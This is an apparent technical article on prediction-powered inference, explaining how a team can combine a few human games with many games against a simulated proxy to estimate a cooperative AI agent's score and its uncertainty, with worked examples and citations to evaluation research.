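A team that tests its agent with people may need fewer human games if it also has many games with a proxy. The average from the proxy games is precise but probably wrong, and the team can use a small set of human games to estimate the error. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions, and for calculating how uncertain the result is. The method does not assume that the predictions are good.

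### The estimate and its error

Suppose the agent plays N games with the proxy. In a separate set of n deals, it plays each deal once with a person and once with the proxy. Then

corrected score = (average of the N proxy games) + (average human-minus-proxy difference in the n matched pairs).

Suppose 1,000 proxy games average 60 points, with a standard deviation (SD) of 18. In 40 matched pairs, people average 47 points and the proxy averages 59, a difference of 12. The corrected score is therefore 60 − 12 = 48. This is one point above the plain human average because the 40 deals were slightly harder than usual for the proxy, which suggests they were slightly harder for people too.

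The variance of the corrected score has two parts:

variance = (variance of the paired differences)/n + (variance of the proxy scores)/N.

If human scores have an SD of 20, simulated scores have an SD of 18, and matched games have a correlation of 0.69, the paired differences have a variance of 20² + 18² − 2 × 0.69 × 20 × 18, or about 227. The variance of the corrected score is then 227/40 + 324/1,000 = 6.0, and its standard error is about 2.4. The 40 human games alone would have a standard error of 20/√40, or about 3.2.

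If matched games are uncorrelated, the paired differences have a variance of 724 and the standard error rises to 4.3. The team would get a more precise estimate from the human games alone, because each difference contains the random variation of two unrelated games instead of one. With these SDs, the correction helps only if the correlation is above 0.47.

Playing more proxy games would barely reduce the uncertainty, since nearly all of it comes from the 40 pairs. Using 10,000 proxy games instead of 1,000 would lower the standard error by less than 0.1.

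### A weight on the proxy

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this weakness by giving the proxy an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected score = human average + λ × (proxy average in the N games − proxy average in the matched games).

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the proxy. If ρ is the correlation between matched games, the best weight is

λ = ρ × (SD of human scores)/(SD of proxy scores) / (1 + n/N).

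In the example this is 0.74, and the corrected score is 47 + 0.74 × (60 − 59) = 47.7. Here is what the weight does at other correlations, with everything else unchanged:

| Correlation of matched games | Standard error, λ = 1 | Standard error, best λ | Human games needed for the same precision without a proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.29 | 3.16 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 3.61 | 3.02 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 3.07 | 2.76 | 53 |
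| 0.69 | 2.45 | 2.33 | 74 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 181 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the team saves only four human games. To save many more, it needs a proxy that accurately predicts which games will go badly.

The table assumes that the team knows the best weight, but in practice it has to estimate the correlation from the same 40 games. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the *PPI++* paper's promise of results that "always improve" on human data alone holds only for large samples. If scores follow a bell curve and proxy games are unlimited, the estimated weight helps with n human games only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.16 for 40 games and 0.35 for ten. Below the threshold, the loss is usually small. With 40 games and no correlation, the standard error would rise from 3.16 to 3.20.

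The reported confidence interval also tends to be too narrow, because the team picks the weight that makes these particular 40 games look least variable. Mani and colleagues analyse a standard remedy, which is to split the human games in half, use each half to set the weight for the other, and average the two results. This raises the threshold to 0.24 for 40 games. A team could also fix the weight in advance, using an earlier study. Any weight chosen before the human games are played leaves the estimate unbiased, and a poor choice only makes it less precise.

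### What has to be random

The corrected score is unbiased if the matched deals are a random sample of the deals the team cares about and the people are a random sample of the population the team wants to describe. The simplest way to satisfy the first condition is to draw 1,040 deals, pick 40 at random for people to play, and have the proxy play all 1,040.

If the proxy instead plays in five Overcooked kitchens but people play only in Cramped Room, the average difference describes only Cramped Room, and the team has no reason to apply it to Counter Circuit. Dropping people who quit early can bias the correction in a similar way.

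The proxy must also be independent of the human games that correct it. If a team retrains its clone on the 40 games and then measures its error on the same games, the clone will match those 40 people better than it matches anyone else, and the correction will be too small.

### What makes two games a match

A human game and a simulated game can be "matched" by using the same agent, kitchen or deck, seat, and random seed for the agent. The moves will still differ. In Hanabi, once a person gives a hint that the proxy would not have given, the two games diverge, and their final scores may be barely related.

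Suppose the deck accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, both for people and for the proxy, and the relative difficulty of the decks is identical for both. Single matched games would still have a correlation of only 0.30. But the proxy can play each deck hundreds of times, and averaging those games removes most of the luck from its scores. That raises the correlation to √0.30, or about 0.55. The 40 human games in the earlier example would then be worth about 56 instead of 44.

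Overcooked can provide even less basis for matching human games with proxy games. If every game in a kitchen starts from the same position, no human game corresponds to a particular proxy game, so the expected correlation within that kitchen is zero. Scores would still correlate across kitchens, because some kitchens are easier, but a team can remove this variation without a proxy by having people play equally often in each kitchen. The method therefore helps most when there are more decks, kitchens or customer requests than people can cover.

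Comparing two agents is even harder, because subtracting one agent's score from the other's largely cancels out the deck difficulty that made the proxy's scores informative.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested the method on robot arms that pick up objects. There is no human partner in this work, and the simulator stands in for the physical world. But it does involve agents that act over many steps, where one small difference can change everything that follows. The researchers matched each physical trial with simulated trials of the same object from nearly the same starting position, using the same random seed. They averaged 20 simulated trials around each position to reduce noise. With 60 matched pairs, they found:

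| Control program | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, without the hardest position | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows come from the same robot and simulator. The simulator's results showed that one starting position was hard, but they did not predict which trials from the other three would fail. A correlation measured on a mixture of easy and hard situations can therefore disappear when all the situations are about equally hard.

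The savings also depend on a statistical guarantee, which assumes that the objects in the physical trials and the extra simulations are random samples from one population. They were not. The physical trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the extra simulations used objects from an existing online collection, after Badithela and colleagues removed those with no real counterpart.

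### A new agent needs its own correction

The 12-point correction applies only to the agent that played the 40 games. Next month's agent would need its own games with people, because the proxy may overstate its performance by 30 points, or not at all. Badithela and colleagues note that in robotics, too, the gap between simulated and real results can vary with the program being tested.

A team with human scores for several agents can check how well corrections carry over. It leaves out one agent, averages the human-minus-proxy difference over the others, applies that correction to the agent it left out, and compares the result with that agent's human score. It then repeats this for every agent. For the four imaginary agents from the first section, the test gives:

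| Agent left out | Score with people | Proxy X, corrected | Proxy Y, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 115 | 53 |
| B | 100 | 102 | 80 |
| C | 80 | 75 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 68 | 127 |

Proxy X overrates every agent by 70 to 80 points, so a correction learned on three agents works on the fourth and reduces the average error from 74 points to 5. Proxy Y underrates good agents and overrates bad ones, so correcting it the same way increases its average error from 32.5 points to 43.

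Even for X, four agents provide little information about a fifth. If the errors follow a bell curve and the new agent comes from the same population as the old ones, a 95% interval for its corrected score extends about 17 points either way. More human games with the four old agents would not narrow the interval much, so the team would need human scores for more agents.

The new agent may also have been developed differently from all the old ones. The average correction from the original four agents would give the version of B retrained against proxy X a score of 126, above every other agent, but it scores only 85 with people. Leaving out one of the original agents at a time would not have revealed this error. To test whether a correction works for agents trained this way, a team has to include agents trained against the proxy and leave them all out together when calculating the correction.

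*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* describes another way a correction could fail. Developers sometimes build a simulated user from a recorded session in which a bad agent annoyed the real person. If the profile treats that annoyance as part of the person's character, the simulated user will keep criticising a new agent that does everything right. Zhou and colleagues reproduced this fault deliberately. A correction learned on poor agents would not account for the unfair criticism of a good one.

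Zerhoudi's correction for survey answers also depended on the error being stable. It removed 12.3 percentage points of error on the questions where the error was most uniform across countries, but only 1.9 points where it was least uniform.

A team can safely reuse the old weight λ for a new agent, but not the old correction. A wrong weight makes the estimate less precise, whereas a wrong correction biases it, so the team still needs some human games with the new agent.

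### When simulated participants count as evidence

Social scientists face a similar choice when they use language models in place of survey respondents or experimental participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to justify this. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in some known cases, then treat the two as interchangeable in related cases. In statistical calibration, which includes prediction-powered inference, they collect human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the simulated ones.

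Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for many exploratory purposes, such as finding confusing instructions or choosing which of several designs to test on people. They reject it for confirmatory research, which aims to establish that an effect exists. Simply substituting simulated data for human data would require that the model had not seen the test material in training and that its errors did not distort the quantity being estimated. High accuracy does not ensure the second condition. In one simulation they cite, labels that were 90% accurate produced an estimate with a bias of about 30% and 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

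For human proxies, the equivalent danger is an error that depends on the agent, as proxy Y's does.

In one cited test on 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A developer who used such a simulation to decide whether a change matters would often see an improvement that would not appear with real people.

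Calibration avoids this bias, but so far the gains have been small. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers added 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The resulting estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. The formula for an average gives about the same gain when the correlation between predicted and human decisions is 0.35. Two large social surveys showed gains of up to 14%. In all these studies, people answered questions separately, and nobody's answer changed what the next person saw. We therefore can't infer from them how large the gain would be in joint play, where shared decks might raise the correlation and diverging moves would lower it.

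Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the bias would be equally satisfied using that data alone. In the worked example, the best weight makes the estimate from 40 human games and the simulated ones as precise as an estimate from 74 human games alone. At the rates in the TALENTS study, the 34 games saved would cost about $100, which hardly justifies the extra analysis. The method makes more sense when participants are expensive, such as doctors or pilots.

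Simulated users can mislead even in exploratory work. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 studies for companies that used simulated users, and offers the results as hypotheses to test with people. In one study, simulated clients preferred one revision of a contract by 17 percentage points when they had detailed personal profiles, but preferred the other by 15.5 points when they didn't. Other parts of the prompt also changed, so the profiles may not be the only cause. Still, a team that relied on either prompt to choose which revision to test on people could have discarded the better one.

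### The right size in the wrong places

An average correction can fix a proxy's overall level, but not errors in how it ranks cases. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) measured these two errors separately for simulated participants. They rebuilt 12 published experiments, including money-sharing games and tests of how wording affects choices. Ten language models played the original participants under four kinds of instructions, ranging from no description of the participant to a full life story. The researchers ran the original statistical analyses on the simulated answers and compared the effect sizes with the human ones.

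Their effect consistency score is

score = ρ × 2σₐσₕ / (σₐ² + σₕ² + (μₐ − μₕ)²),

where μₐ and σₐ are the mean and SD of the simulated effects, and μₕ and σₕ are those of the human effects. The correlation ρ is high if the effects that are large in people are also large in the simulation. The fraction is 1 if the two sets have the same mean and spread, and smaller otherwise.

The formula gives proxy X only 0.14 on agents' scores, almost entirely because its average is wrong. Subtracting its average error of 74 points raises this to 0.98. Simulated participants score low mainly because their ρ is low. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.265, with a fraction of 0.90 but a ρ of only 0.29. A perfect repetition of the human studies would score about 0.93 after allowing for sampling noise. No combination had a ρ above 0.31, so adjusting the mean and spread could not raise any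 combination's score above 0.31.

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), a companion paper from the same group, reports somewhat different scores for the benchmark, and its best score, 0.292, comes from a different model. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the conclusion that agreement on effect sizes is poor.

The experiments closest to cooperation were the strategic ones, in which participants decide, for example, how much money to trust a stranger with. Liu and colleagues also scored how often simulated and human data supported the same conclusion, and the strategic experiments had the lowest average, 0.34 compared with 0.46 for social psychology. However, these were text versions of laboratory tasks, and no simulated participant had to work alongside an agent in a kitchen or interpret its hints.
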